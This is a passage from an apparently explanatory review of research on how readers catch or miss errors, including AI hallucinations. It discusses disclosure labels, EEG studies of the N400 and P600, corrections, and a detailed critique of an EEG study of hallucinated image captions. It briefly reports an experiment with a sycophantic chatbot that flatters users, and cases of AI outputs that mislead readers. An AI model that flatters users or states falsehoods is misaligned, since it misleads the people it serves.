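Labels on images have lowered belief more consistently. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), labels on posts with AI-generated images lowered belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. Lower belief is useful when a claim is false, but a label that made people doubt everything would produce the same result. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label reduced trust in news headlines even when they were true or a person had written them. Readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

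In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Participants saw the same comments either under one of four labels or with no label. In reality, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

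| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The AI label did not help people tell sound comments from fallacious ones any better than no label did, nor did it make them distrust sound comments. The labels that gave a human the main role had a large effect. Under these labels, people rated fallacious comments almost as highly as sound ones. They also finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, which suggests that they read less critically.

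Nahar and colleagues' comparison with unlabelled comments shows that the human label made readers less alert. If they had compared only the AI and human labels, they might have concluded instead that an AI label makes readers more alert. The Mandarin and Czech EEG experiments had no unlabelled condition, so they cannot show whether believing the author was an AI reduced the N400 or believing the author was human increased it.

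The result may also bear on how fabricated quotations got through the editing of Rosenbaum's book, which had a human author's name on the cover. But the participants had much more help than an editor checking quotations does. A reader can find a fallacy by examining the argument, without knowing any facts about the subject. The participants had also just read an introduction to fallacies, and half of the comments contained one.

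Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled material. When only some items carry a warning that they are disputed, people find the rest more credible, according to the research summarised in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, and it persists even when people know how the labelling works. AI labels might have the same side effect, making readers more trusting of errors in human writing and of AI text that someone has failed to label. The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of AI and human profiles.

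Few studies so far have isolated the effect of a label. A 2026 review of studies on journalism, *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, found only ten on disclosing AI use, and several of these varied the supposed author at the same time.

People using a chatbot already know that its text comes from AI, so a label stating this gives them no new information. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people who used a sycophantic chatbot, one inclined to agree with its users and flatter them. Some of them saw a banner above the conversation throughout. A banner stating only that the system was an AI made no significant difference to people's opinion of the chatbot, compared with no banner. A banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic slightly reduced their trust in it and made them less inclined to use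 it again, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

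## What happens in the brain when a reader catches or misses an error?

When a reader accepts a false sentence, the reader's brain may not have responded to the error, or it may have responded without the reader objecting. The reader's answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have used EEG to look for brain responses to errors that people miss. Most of this work concerns two responses, the N400 and the later P600.

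In 2004, researchers in the Netherlands compared how people respond to false and senseless sentences. Their 30 participants read sentences such as "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", which is true, as most Dutch people know. Changing "yellow" to "white" makes the sentence false, while changing it to "sour" makes it senseless, because trains have no taste. There were 40 sentences of each kind.

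Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The effect started about 300 milliseconds after the word in both cases and was only slightly larger for "sour". Other differences between the three words, such as how common they are, might explain these results. Dudschig, Maienborn and Kaup (2016) adapted the experiment to use the same critical word in every version, and reported results in line with the Dutch ones.

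According to an older theory, readers first work out what a sentence means and only then compare it with what they know about the world. If so, the response to "white" should have come later than the response to "sour", but it didn't. This fits the view of Richter and colleagues that readers check text against their knowledge quickly and routinely. But a larger N400 after "white" doesn't mean the reader has judged the sentence false.

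### Why the N400 is not a lie detector

The N400 depends mostly on how well a word fits what the reader expects and has just read. Words that make a sentence true usually fit better than words that make it false, but there are many exceptions. In a cartoon-like story about an amorous peanut, "the peanut is in love" produces a smaller N400 at its last word than "the peanut is salted". Statements about unfamiliar facts also raised the N400 in Filimonova and colleagues' experiment.

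A sentence can also be obviously wrong without raising the N400. *A Neurocomputational Model of the N400 and the P600 in Language Processing* (2016) discusses a Dutch sentence that means "the javelin threw the athletes". It produced a larger P600 than a sentence in which the athletes throw the javelin, but not a larger N400. Readers seem to process the word "thrown" easily because it is associated with javelins and athletes, even when the sentence reverses their roles.

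*On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation* (Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Delogu and colleagues that separates association from expectation. The texts began differently, but all ended with John opening "the menu".

| Beginning of the text | "Menu" related to it? | "Menu" expected? | N400 | P600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant | Yes | Yes | Baseline | Baseline |
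| John left the restaurant | Yes | No | No larger | Larger |
| John entered the apartment | No | No | Larger | Larger |

People don't expect someone who has just left a restaurant to open a menu, but the N400 was no larger than when he had just entered. The N400 increased only when the text hadn't mentioned a restaurant. The P600 increased in both unexpected cases, after the researchers corrected for its overlap with the N400.

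These results are a problem for a popular theory of reading, which holds that the effort a word requires is proportional to its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. Language models calculate a probability for every possible next word, so researchers can take surprisal directly from a model and test whether it predicts the size of an ERP. Several studies have found that it predicts the N400 quite well in ordinary text. But expected words in ordinary text are usually also related to the topic, so these studies can't easily show whether the N400 depends on how expected a word is or on how related it is to the topic.

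Krieger and colleagues found that surprisal from language models didn't consistently account for either the N400 or the P600 in data from three German experiments that had varied particular features of the text. The models' probabilities depended partly on simple association, especially in smaller models. Surprisal could therefore explain some of the effect of association on the N400, but not cases in which association removes the N400 effect entirely. It also predicted the P600 poorly, because the P600 responds to expectation but not to association. Krieger and colleagues suggest that the P600 may be the better measure of how unexpected a word really is. Even so, it wouldn't reliably identify false statements, because an unexpected event can still be possible, such as opening a menu after leaving a restaurant.

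If this carries over to AI text, many hallucinations should produce little or no N400 effect. A reader might process "Pasteur" easily in the passage about penicillin, because the name is closely associated with the topic. A false word that a language model assigned a high probability will also have low surprisal when surprisal is calculated with that model.

### Errors that readers catch and errors they miss

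To compare caught errors with missed ones, researchers need errors that the same person catches only some of the time, such as those in the Moses illusion. In *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011) compared hard-to-detect errors, such as the question about where to bury the survivors of an air crash, with easy ones. Only the easy errors produced an N400 effect, but hard errors that people caught produced a late positivity, a positive deflection in the time range of the P600. The researchers found no evidence that the brain unconsciously registered the errors people missed. They concluded that readers who miss such errors don't use the relevant part of the word's meaning.

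Bohan, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, reports a similar experiment in his thesis. The 27 participants read two-sentence stories, with the second sentence appearing one word at a time. In one story about a pay dispute between lorry drivers and their employer, the government rejected the final pay offer. This is wrong because the government would have been making the offer. In the sound version, a union rejected it. Each participant read 90 stories with a hard-to-detect error, 40 with an obvious error (such as washing the floor with a bucket of mud), 45 sound versions of other stories and 45 sound filler stories. Participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed an error, and explained it aloud at the end.

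The participants caught 98% of the obvious errors and 73% of the hard ones. For the hard errors, this gave about 66 recordings of caught errors and 24 of missed errors per person, before excluding recordings spoiled by movement and other interference. The table shows the average voltage, in millionths of a volt, at electrodes along the middle of the head.

| Critical word | 300–500 ms | 500–900 ms |
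|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| Obvious error | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Hard error, caught | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| Hard error, missed | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Obvious errors produced an N400 effect, a drop of 2.2 below correct words, followed by a late positivity. Hard errors that readers caught produced only the late positivity. Errors that readers missed produced no late positivity, but the voltage in the earlier period was lower than for correct words. This difference just missed statistical significance across the midline electrodes as a whole and was clearer towards the front of the head.

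This dip after missed errors could mean that the brain had registered them, but Bohan gives several reasons for caution. The N400 is usually largest over the centre and back of the head, and the dip was further forward. The dip might also be due to chance, because most people missed few errors, and an average of 24 responses is about 1.7 times as noisy as an average of 66. When his laboratory repeated the experiment with spoken stories, the dip did not appear, even though participants caught slightly fewer errors (68.4%), which gave more missed ones to analyse.

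He also suggests that the dip could reflect low confidence. In a study by Eimer and Mazza, people looked for changes in a display of faces and rated how sure they were of each answer. Their brain responses were more negative when they were unsure. This could connect the EEG results with Beucler and colleagues' finding that people who fall for the Moses illusion are less confident than when they answer questions without errors. But an unsure reader may not have registered the particular error, because an unfamiliar topic could also make someone unsure.

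Whether caught errors produce an N400 effect may depend on the language. Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*, ran three experiments with spoken sentences. In the first, German speakers did a German version of the 2011 experiment, and the hard errors they caught produced both an N400 effect and a late positivity. The other two experiments, one in German and one in English, used a slightly different task and confirmed that the N400 effect differed between the languages. Tune and colleagues think that how much listeners rely on the word's form and on expectations from the context depends on the language.

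In German, the response in the N400 period was more negative for caught errors than for missed ones, but in Bohan's English data it was more negative for missed ones. The same N400 result could therefore lead researchers to opposite conclusions about whether a reader caught an error, depending on the language. The late positivity is more consistent, since it followed caught errors in both languages.

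### Undetected errors of grammar

The best evidence that the brain can respond to errors people miss comes from research on grammar. In *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness*, Batterink and Neville (2013) had participants read sentences one word at a time. Some sentences had a word in an impossible place, such as "We drank Lisa's by brandy the fire in the lobby". To make participants miss more errors, the researchers distracted them on each trial with a tone, whose pitch they had to report as quickly as possible. In sentences with an error, the tone came either 200 milliseconds before the misplaced word or well after it. After each sentence, participants judged whether it was grammatical.

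Of 45 participants, 43 completed both sessions, and the researchers analysed the 24 who had at least 13 usable trials in every condition. These 24 caught 89% of the errors when the tone came late, but only 51% when it came just before the critical word. They rejected 6% of the correct sentences in both cases, so the early tone hadn't simply made them more willing to accept everything. Their average d′ fell from 3.0 with the late tone to 1.6 with the early one.

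The analysis covered 1,312 errors that people caught when the tone was late, or about 55 per person. With the early tone, each category had between 674 and 753 trials across all participants, or about 28 to 31 per person. The table gives the difference in voltage between errors and correct words, in millionths of a volt.

| Timing of the tone and outcome | 100–400 ms, front and centre of the head | 900–1,200 ms, back of the head |
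|---|---|---|
| Late tone, error caught | −1.1 | 3.2 |
| Early tone, error caught | −0.94 | 1.5 |
| Early tone, error missed | −1.7 | No reliable difference |

Errors produced an early negative response whether or not people caught them, but only caught errors produced a late positive response. Missed errors were followed by a second negative response, which lasted from about 540 milliseconds to the end of the recorded period. Batterink and Neville suggest that the brain first analyses grammar automatically and normally passes any problem to slower, conscious processes. If the tone prevents this, the automatic analysis may continue.

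The response times seem to support Batterink and Neville, but they have another possible explanation. When the tone came early, people took a median of 712 milliseconds to report its pitch if they went on to miss an error, and 678 milliseconds if the sentence was correct. They had accepted the sentence in both cases, so Batterink and Neville attribute the delay to the unnoticed error. But people may have missed errors on the trials where the tone was hard to identify and took most of their attention. The comparison included nearly all trials with correct sentences, whether the tone was easy or hard. Slow responses to the tone could therefore have caused the misses, rather than resulted from the errors.

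The early brain response could also come from a difference in the word before the critical one, which was "Lisa's" in the faulty sentence and "brandy" in the correct one. Small differences in voltage appeared even before the critical word was shown. The researchers argue that these differences were too brief and inconsistent to explain the result, which also resembles results from experiments with better-matched sentences. That seems reasonable, although the differences make the exact size of the early response less certain.

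Other work also suggests that the brain can register grammatical errors without a person noticing them. Jiménez-Ortega, Badaya and colleagues (2021), in *The Automatic but Flexible and Content-Dependent Nature of Syntax*, cite earlier experiments in which grammatical errors hidden by masking produced ERPs similar to those after visible errors. *Abnormal language-related oscillatory responses in primary progressive aphasia* is about people with a disease that gradually destroys language. Nearly all of them performed close to chance at detecting grammatical errors, yet their brain rhythms changed in response to the errors, most strongly in patients with milder impairment.

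This is consistent with Sanford and colleagues' findings, because errors of grammar and errors of fact require different kinds of checking. A reader can recognise a misplaced "by" from the surrounding words alone, but has to compare "Pasteur" with memory to recognise it as the wrong name. If the reader never makes that comparison, the brain may have no mismatch to respond to. The evidence for unconscious detection is best for grammatical errors, which hallucinations rarely contain, and weak for factual errors.

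### Does the late positivity reflect the error or the task?

The late positivity, or P600, is the response that most consistently separates caught errors from missed ones, but researchers disagree about its cause. Many think it reflects work to interpret the sentence. Bohan describes a theory by Van Herten, Kolk and Chwilla, who used phrases such as "the cat that fled from the mice". Readers expect a cat to chase mice, but the grammar means that this cat is running away from them. On their account, the P600 appears when readers notice this conflict and go back to check their first analysis. Kuperberg proposed instead that readers continue analysing meaning and grammar rather than starting again, and that the P600 reflects this continued analysis.

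According to a rival explanation, the late positivity is a P3b, a response that is not specific to language. The P3b belongs to a family of positive responses known as the P300, and it follows almost any event that a person is looking for or has to act on. If people count rare high tones in a series of low ones, for example, each high tone produces a P3b. The response comes later when an event takes longer to recognise, so a subtle error in a sentence could produce a P3b well after 300 milliseconds.

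Bohan's task fits this explanation well. His participants were looking for errors and pressed a button as soon as they found one, but waited until the end of a sound sentence to accept it. Catching an error therefore also required an immediate decision and movement. He thinks the demands of the task probably account for part of the late positivity.

Batterink and Neville's results also give the P3b explanation some support. The tones in their experiment produced a P300, and when a tone came just before an error, the late positivity to the error started later and was about half as large. The researchers think the brain may not have had time to recover from its response to the tone, which would make sense if the tone and the error drew on the same general process. They accept that the late positivity may reflect something as general as monitoring or updating working memory.

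Rao and colleagues' experiment on grammar fits less well with the idea that the P600 is a P3b. Errors produced almost no P600 when readers believed that a person had written the sentences, even though the analysis included only errors that the readers had recognised. A P3b should have appeared whoever they thought the author was. However, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. In 2003, Frisch and colleagues also argued that the P600 is not just a P300, based on results from patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. The P600 could contain both a P3b and a response to the difficulty of the sentence.

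Researchers can test the P3b explanation by lining up the recordings with the button press instead of the word. If the time between the positivity and the press stays constant, the positivity probably has more to do with recognising a target than with repairing a sentence. Researchers can also ask people to look for something other than errors. A fact-checker looking for every medical claim in a chatbot's answer might produce a P3b to each one, including the true ones, but not to a false date elsewhere in the answer.

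### After a correction

Readers often learn that a statement was false only after they have accepted it. A correction helps, but the falsehood often continues to affect their reasoning, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Keeping Track of Alternative Facts*, which used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to study how people process corrections to short news reports, describes two possible explanations. People may fail to store the correction properly or to connect it with what they read before. Or they may store both versions, which then compete during recall.

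The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people store corrections poorly, a clearer correction should help. If they remember both the false statement and the correction, they may also need a reminder when they use the information.

In a study presented at a 2026 conference on the neuroscience of language, researchers told some participants that a story was fake and others that it was factual. While participants silently recalled the story, their patterns of brain activity reliably showed which they had been told. The researchers conclude that the brain first stores a fake story as if it were true and revises it during later recall. In a second experiment, people remembered the story more accurately if they were warned again, just before recalling it, that it was fake.

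The result gives some support to reminders, but remembering a fake story accurately is not the same as disbelieving it, and the story may still influence someone who remembers it well. The conclusion about initial storage is less certain than the finding about recall, because similar brain activity in both groups during a story could mean that people process it in the same way or that the method is not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

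After a false claim is corrected, people may also keep believing conclusions they drew from it. In *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) propose that readers spontaneously draw broader conclusions from misinformation, such as how the person it concerns tends to behave. They base this on two experiments, the first with 263 American adults. For instance, Gemini's false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs might lead a reader to think that he likes to interfere in politics. That impression may remain after the reader learns that he didn't intervene, because the correction concerns only the one event.

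## What did brain recordings of people reading AI hallucinations find?

Most EEG research on caught and missed errors uses sentences that researchers wrote to be wrong. In a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Zhu and colleagues instead used errors made by an AI system. They recorded the EEG of 27 people who were checking image captions written by a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When people recognised a hallucination, their brain responses to the false word differed from their responses to correct words, but the researchers found no significant difference when people missed one.

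Zhu and colleagues conclude that missed hallucinations "failed to trigger the standard neurocognitive fact verification pathway". This conclusion goes well beyond their data, mainly because the participants missed so few hallucinations.

On each of 120 trials, participants looked at an image for six seconds and then read a caption one word at a time, at 750 milliseconds each. They judged from memory whether the caption matched the image. This pace of 80 words a minute is much slower than normal reading, and participants could not go back to an earlier word. They were right 84.29% of the time on average. The least accurate person judged 85 captions correctly, and the two most accurate each judged 112 correctly.

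### Brain responses in four time windows

Zhu and colleagues divided the scalp into seven regions and the time after each word into four windows. The first two windows cover the N100, a negative deflection at about 100 milliseconds, and the P200, a positive one at about 200 milliseconds. Researchers usually link both to perception and attention. The last two windows cover the N400 and the P600. The table shows the number of regions where each comparison was statistically significant after a correction for testing all seven.

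| Time after the word | Recognised vs correct words | Recognised vs missed | Missed vs correct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–120 ms (N100) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 120–280 ms (P200) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 280–550 ms (N400) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 550–750 ms (P600) | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Brain responses to recognised hallucinations differed most from responses to correct words in the last time window. This agrees with older experiments by Sanford and colleagues and by Bohan, in which errors people caught produced a late positivity.

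The published figures for this late response conflict in the parietal region, towards the back of the head. A P600 is usually strongest over the centre and back. The main text reports a very clear parietal effect (F = 15.1, or p of about 0.0006), but the appendix gives p = 0.11 for what seems to be the same comparison, since the two sets of figures match in most other regions. One of the parietal figures is probably a mistake. The table above follows the appendix.

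The differences in the earliest window are hard to explain as a response to meaning, because by most estimates readers need more than 120 milliseconds to understand a written word. The differences could instead come from expectations that the image created, from the length or position of the words, or from chance.

Zhu and colleagues also interpret the early responses as signs of attention and cognitive load, the N400 as a sign of semantic understanding, and the P600 as a sign of inference and memory retrieval. The experiment didn't vary these processes separately, so it can't confirm this interpretation. A P600 after a false word could reflect memory retrieval, but it could also have several other explanations.

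The most direct test of the researchers' conclusion is the comparison between recognised and missed hallucinations. Even if only the recognised ones differ significantly from correct words, the two kinds may not differ from each other. The direct comparison found a significant difference in four of the 28 combinations of window and region. All four remain significant if the correction covers all 28 tests, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

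However, the four results don't consistently show a distinct response to recognised hallucinations. In two of the four places (the back of the head in the first window and the parietal region in the second), neither recognised nor missed hallucinations differed significantly from correct words. In the parietal region, the p-values suggest that the responses to recognised and missed hallucinations lay on opposite sides of the response to correct words. Similarly, in Bohan's data, the late voltage was lower after missed errors than after correct words. This may be noise in both experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that the brain responds to a missed error as it does to a correct word.

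### Predicting hallucinations from the EEG

Zhu and colleagues also trained programs to distinguish hallucinated words from correct ones using only the EEG. They summarised the activity after each word in 760 numbers, taken from four of the seven regions. In one test, a program learned from part of a person's recordings and classified the words in the rest. In the other, it learned from 26 people and classified the words that the 27th was reading. The second test is usually harder, because brain signals differ from person to person, but it is closer to how people would want to use such a program.

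The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a program scores a randomly chosen hallucinated word higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. For recognised hallucinations, the five programs had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.86 on words read by a new person, and 0.85 to 0.98 on whole captions. Captions are easier because a program can combine the signals from all their words. For missed hallucinations, the AUCs were close to guessing, at 0.50 to 0.53 for words and 0.54 to 0.57 for captions.

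The appendix also reports recall, or hit rate, which is the share of hallucinations that a program flagged. The programs perform much worse on this measure. The table shows recall for recognised hallucinations when a program was tested on a new person.

| Program | AUC, words | Recall, words | AUC, captions | Recall, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 37% | 0.95 | 47% |
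| Random forest | 0.79 | 12% | 0.94 | 2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.84 | 21% | 0.85 | 3% |
| Simple neural network | 0.83 | 35% | 0.98 | 82% |
| Attention-based network | 0.80 | 44% | 0.98 | 74% |

The random forest ranked captions very well (AUC) but flagged only 2% of the hallucinated ones (recall). These figures can both be right because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while recall also depends on the cut-off for flagging a caption. In the terms used for human readers, this program had good sensitivity and an extremely high criterion. Recall alone can't show how many correct captions it would flag at a lower cut-off. Even the best program for words flagged fewer than half of the hallucinations that the reader had recognised.

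Recall for missed hallucinations was zero or near zero in most cases and never above 12%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program with a very high cut-off would flag few of them anyway.

Zhu and colleagues infer from these results that the EEG contains useful information about a hallucination only if the reader recognises it. But they also trained programs to tell recognised hallucinations from missed ones, and this failed too, with AUCs between 0.46 and 0.55. If missed hallucinations looked like correct words in the EEG, the programs should have distinguished recognised hallucinations from missed ones about as well as from correct words. They probably failed because they had too few missed hallucinations to learn from, which could also explain why they couldn't tell missed hallucinations from correct words.

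The shortage is most serious when a program is trained on one person's data. The researchers split each person's data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. If someone missed seven captions, at least three of the ten parts contain no missed captions, and AUC is undefined for a part with only one kind of caption.

As a better test, researchers could take a program already trained to separate recognised hallucinations from correct words and, without further training, use it to score the missed hallucinations. If these scored no higher than correct words, the claim that missed hallucinations produce no response would be more convincing. If they scored between correct words and recognised hallucinations, readers might be partly registering errors that they go on to accept.

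The choice of features also favoured recognised hallucinations. Zhu and colleagues picked the four regions because these had shown strong effects in the earlier comparisons, where only recognised hallucinations had differed significantly from correct words. Using the same data to choose and test the features created a further risk of circularity. The researchers repeated the analysis with features chosen only from the training data and report no significant change, which largely resolves that concern. The repeated analysis doesn't address the possibility that missed hallucinations might affect other regions.

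In the appendix, Zhu and colleagues compare their EEG method with four ways of finding hallucinations without a human reader, such as asking the model again to see whether its answers agree. They report an AUC of 0.931 for EEG and 0.851 to 0.892 for the others. The EEG figure is supposed to come from the attention-based network tested on new people, but in the main results that network has an AUC of 0.80 for words and 0.98 for captions. The number 0.9310 appears in the recall table, as the share of recognised hallucinated captions that the same network flagged when trained on one person's data. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

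The comparison between EEG and software would be hard to interpret even with the right figure. Zhu and colleagues attribute EEG's advantage partly to averaging the signals of all 27 participants, so they may be comparing a panel of readers with a single piece of software. If the figure also leaves out missed hallucinations, as the high AUCs in the main results do, the software had a harder task.

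### Too few misses

Participants gave about 19 wrong answers each. The accuracy figures for each type of caption imply that in about seven of these they missed a hallucination, and in the rest they rejected an accurate caption. The average brain response to a missed hallucination therefore comes from only about seven trials per person, or fewer if blinks or movement spoiled some of them.

An average of seven trials is three times as noisy as an average of 63. Other researchers routinely exclude people with so few trials. Batterink and Neville analysed only people with at least 13 usable trials in every condition. *An ERP study on verb bias and thematic role assignment*, an experiment on Indonesian sentences, required at least ten and excluded nine of its 44 participants for having fewer. Zhu and colleagues' reported statistics imply that they kept all 27 people, including the two who gave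 only eight wrong answers of any kind.

Adding trials can improve an experiment as much as adding people. According to an analysis cited in *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, a study of 24 people would detect an ERP difference of half a microvolt about 54% of the time with 45 trials per person, and about 89% of the time with 90. In *Temporal Stability of Neural Markers of Motivated and Voluntary Attention*, results became much less consistent when the analysis used 100 trials per condition instead of 300.

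Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that each person saw relatively few hallucinated words, but argue that their null result is informative. They calculate that with 27 people they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.462 or more, and conclude that no medium or large effect exists. This effect size, d_z, is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people.

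The calculation seems to be wrong. For a two-sided paired test at the usual 5% level, the smallest effect that 27 people give an 80% chance of detecting is about

d_z = (2.06 + 0.86) / √27 = 0.56

Here 2.06 is the value the test statistic must exceed to be significant with 27 people, and 0.86 is the margin needed for it to do so 80% of the time. The chance of detecting an effect of 0.462 is only about 64%, and correcting for testing several regions lowers it further.

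A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect has a 20% chance of missing it, so a null result can't prove that the effect is absent. A confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effect sizes the data rule out. In the frontal region between 120 and 280 milliseconds, the reported statistic for missed hallucinations against correct words implies a standardized effect size (d_z) of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.74. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, so the data are compatible both with no effect and with quite a strong one.

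There is a further problem with using d_z to judge how strongly the brain responds. Noisy averages vary more from person to person, which makes d_z smaller even if the response itself stays the same. *Power Contours*, a paper on how many people and how many trials an experiment needs, gives figures that show how much this can matter. In its example of a P200, the average effect is 1.93 microvolts. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.64, and single trials vary within a person with a standard deviation of 13.8. With k trials per person, the effect size is

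d = 1.93 / √(1.64² + 13.8² / k)

| Trials per person | Effect size | Chance of detection with 27 people |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | About 42% |
| 50 | 0.76 | About 97% |

The brain response is the same in both rows. These figures come from a different experiment, and Zhu and colleagues' recordings may have been more or less noisy. Still, an experiment with seven trials per person could easily miss a response that one with 50 would almost always detect.

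The missed hallucinations may therefore have produced no response, a weaker response than the recognised ones, or one that differed in some other way. The paper's lay summary is worded a little more carefully than its abstract, and describes the responses to missed hallucinations as "much weaker or absent". The four significant differences between recognised and missed hallucinations are evidence that the responses differed, but they don't show that missed hallucinations produced no response.

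Zhu and colleagues also suggest that people who miss a hallucination may "still subconsciously register semantic conflict". They base this on finding no significant difference between recognised and missed hallucinations in the N400 window. But missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from correct words in that window either, so the same reasoning could equally be used to conclude that people register no conflict at all. The data slightly favour this second reading. In five of the seven regions, the difference between recognised and missed hallucinations fell just short of significance (corrected p = 0.057). The corrected p-values for missed hallucinations against correct words were all above 0.6.

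### Whether people checked the words they missed

Even if a much larger experiment confirmed that missed hallucinations and correct words produce identical brain responses, this wouldn't show that people had failed to check the missed words. People presumably check correct words too, and find that they match. Someone who misremembers a red car in the image as blue, and then reads "blue", can compare the word with memory and find no mismatch.

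Such memory failures are likely in this experiment, because people had six seconds to take in an image without knowing which details the caption would mention. The caption may also have changed what they remembered. In another experiment, misleading AI summaries of a video reduced the accuracy of people's memory of it from 84% to 45% (reported in Neuroscience News, *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory*, 2026).

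Participants were looking for hallucinations, so the late response to the ones they recognised may be partly a P3b, as it may have been in Bohan's experiment. Zhu and colleagues accept part of this explanation. They think their participants paid more attention to words that helped them find hallucinations, and they note that in earlier EEG studies, including one on reading comprehension, words that answered a question or were relevant to the task produced larger responses. A person who misses a hallucination has not found a target, so a missing P3b would add little to what we know from the person's answer.

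The researchers attribute the misses to the captions being too fluent and coherent to prompt any checking. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare fluent captions with awkward ones. The hallucinations that people did recognise came from the same model and were presumably about as fluent.

### Differences between the words

A fair comparison of the ERPs to false and correct words requires words that match in everything else that affects the ERP, including length, frequency, part of speech and position in the sentence. The Dutch sentences about trains differed in only one word, but captions written by a model don't come in such pairs. If hallucinations are more often adjectives, for example, or tend to come later in the caption, some of the difference between recognised hallucinations and correct words could be due to part of speech or position rather than truth.

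An accidental difference between false and correct words should also affect the brain recordings for missed hallucinations, so the null result for those is weak evidence against such a difference. But the test included so few misses that it could have overlooked an effect, and missed hallucinations may be a different kind of word from recognised ones.

Good evidence supports that last possibility. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used images from the same collection as Zhu and colleagues, and the two papers share an author. Forty volunteers had 15 seconds to find the wrong word, if there was one, in each short description of an image. Five people judged each description. All five noticed the error when a sky was wrongly described as "cloudless", but only one of five noticed when a boat was wrongly described as made of wood.

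Pang and colleagues classified a hallucination as obvious if at least four of the five people found the wrong word. It was elusive if at most two did, or if three did but people typically took more than 12 seconds. This gave 351 obvious hallucinations and 219 elusive ones. The obvious ones tended to involve invented objects or the scene as a whole, while the elusive ones tended to involve materials, small attributes and the relations between nearby things. Because only five people judged each hallucination, some will be in the wrong group, but the overall pattern is believable.

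If the same was true of Zhu and colleagues' captions, their recognised hallucinations included more words like "cloudless" and their missed ones more words like "wood". These two kinds of word could produce different ERPs even if readers noticed neither kind of hallucination. Zhu and colleagues compared hallucinations about objects, attributes and relations and reported no significant differences. But splitting a small number of hallucinations three ways made a difference even harder to detect, so this result doesn't rule one out.

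Researchers could rule out differences between words by comparing responses to the same word in people who caught the error and people who missed it. Any difference would then come from the readers or from how closely they were paying attention at that moment. Some hallucinations should have split the 27 participants fairly evenly between these two groups.

As an additional check on which captions were hallucinated and which were correct, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each one contained false or hallucinated information. In the instructions printed in the appendix, they told GPT-4 to judge from its knowledge of the world and didn't mention the image. World knowledge can show that a caption is absurd, but not whether the boat in a particular picture is wooden. The check therefore adds little assurance that the subtle errors people are most likely to miss were labeled correctly.

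As of early October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or a reanalysis. Zhu and colleagues link to their code and promise to release the recordings. With both, anyone could count the usable misses for each person, compare responses to the same word, and score the missed hallucinations with the existing programs. Collecting more misses will require a new experiment, ideally with captions that people misjudge about half the time.

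### From captions to factual claims

The participants had just seen an image with everything they needed to judge each caption, unlike people checking most of what chatbots write. Someone who reads that Pasteur discovered penicillin in 1928 has to recall a fact learned years earlier to notice the error. If a chatbot invents a dissertation title, the reader has nothing to recall, so no brain response to a mismatch is possible.

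Captions are more like summaries of a document the reader has just finished, though the comparison is loose because a person checking a summary can usually go back to the document. Pang and colleagues' volunteers could look at the image while they judged the description, and they still missed many errors. The median response to the claim about the wooden boat took only 2.3 seconds, so most people seem to have accepted it without looking closely. Forgetting the image therefore can't fully explain misses in tasks of this kind.

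AI errors can also affect people's decisions in ways that a "match" or "no match" judgement doesn't measure. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two experiments, with 295 and 242 people, in which participants chose a medication after reading standard information and a reply from an AI system. In the first experiment, more serious hallucinations changed how participants understood one of the risks and how they weighed how quickly a drug works against how long its effect lasts. These participants had accurate information in front of them, but they were asked to choose a drug, whereas Zhu and colleagues' participants were told to look for errors.

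Zhu and colleagues propose repeating their experiment with experts in medicine, law or science to see how prior knowledge changes the responses. This would help to separate people who lack the relevant fact from people who know it but fail to use it. It would work best if the researchers also asked participants for each fact directly afterwards, as is done in studies of the Moses illusion. For example, if a doctor missed a drug interaction but could name it at once when asked, this would suggest that she knew the fact and failed to use it.

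## Why do people assigned to check AI outputs miss errors, and what helps?

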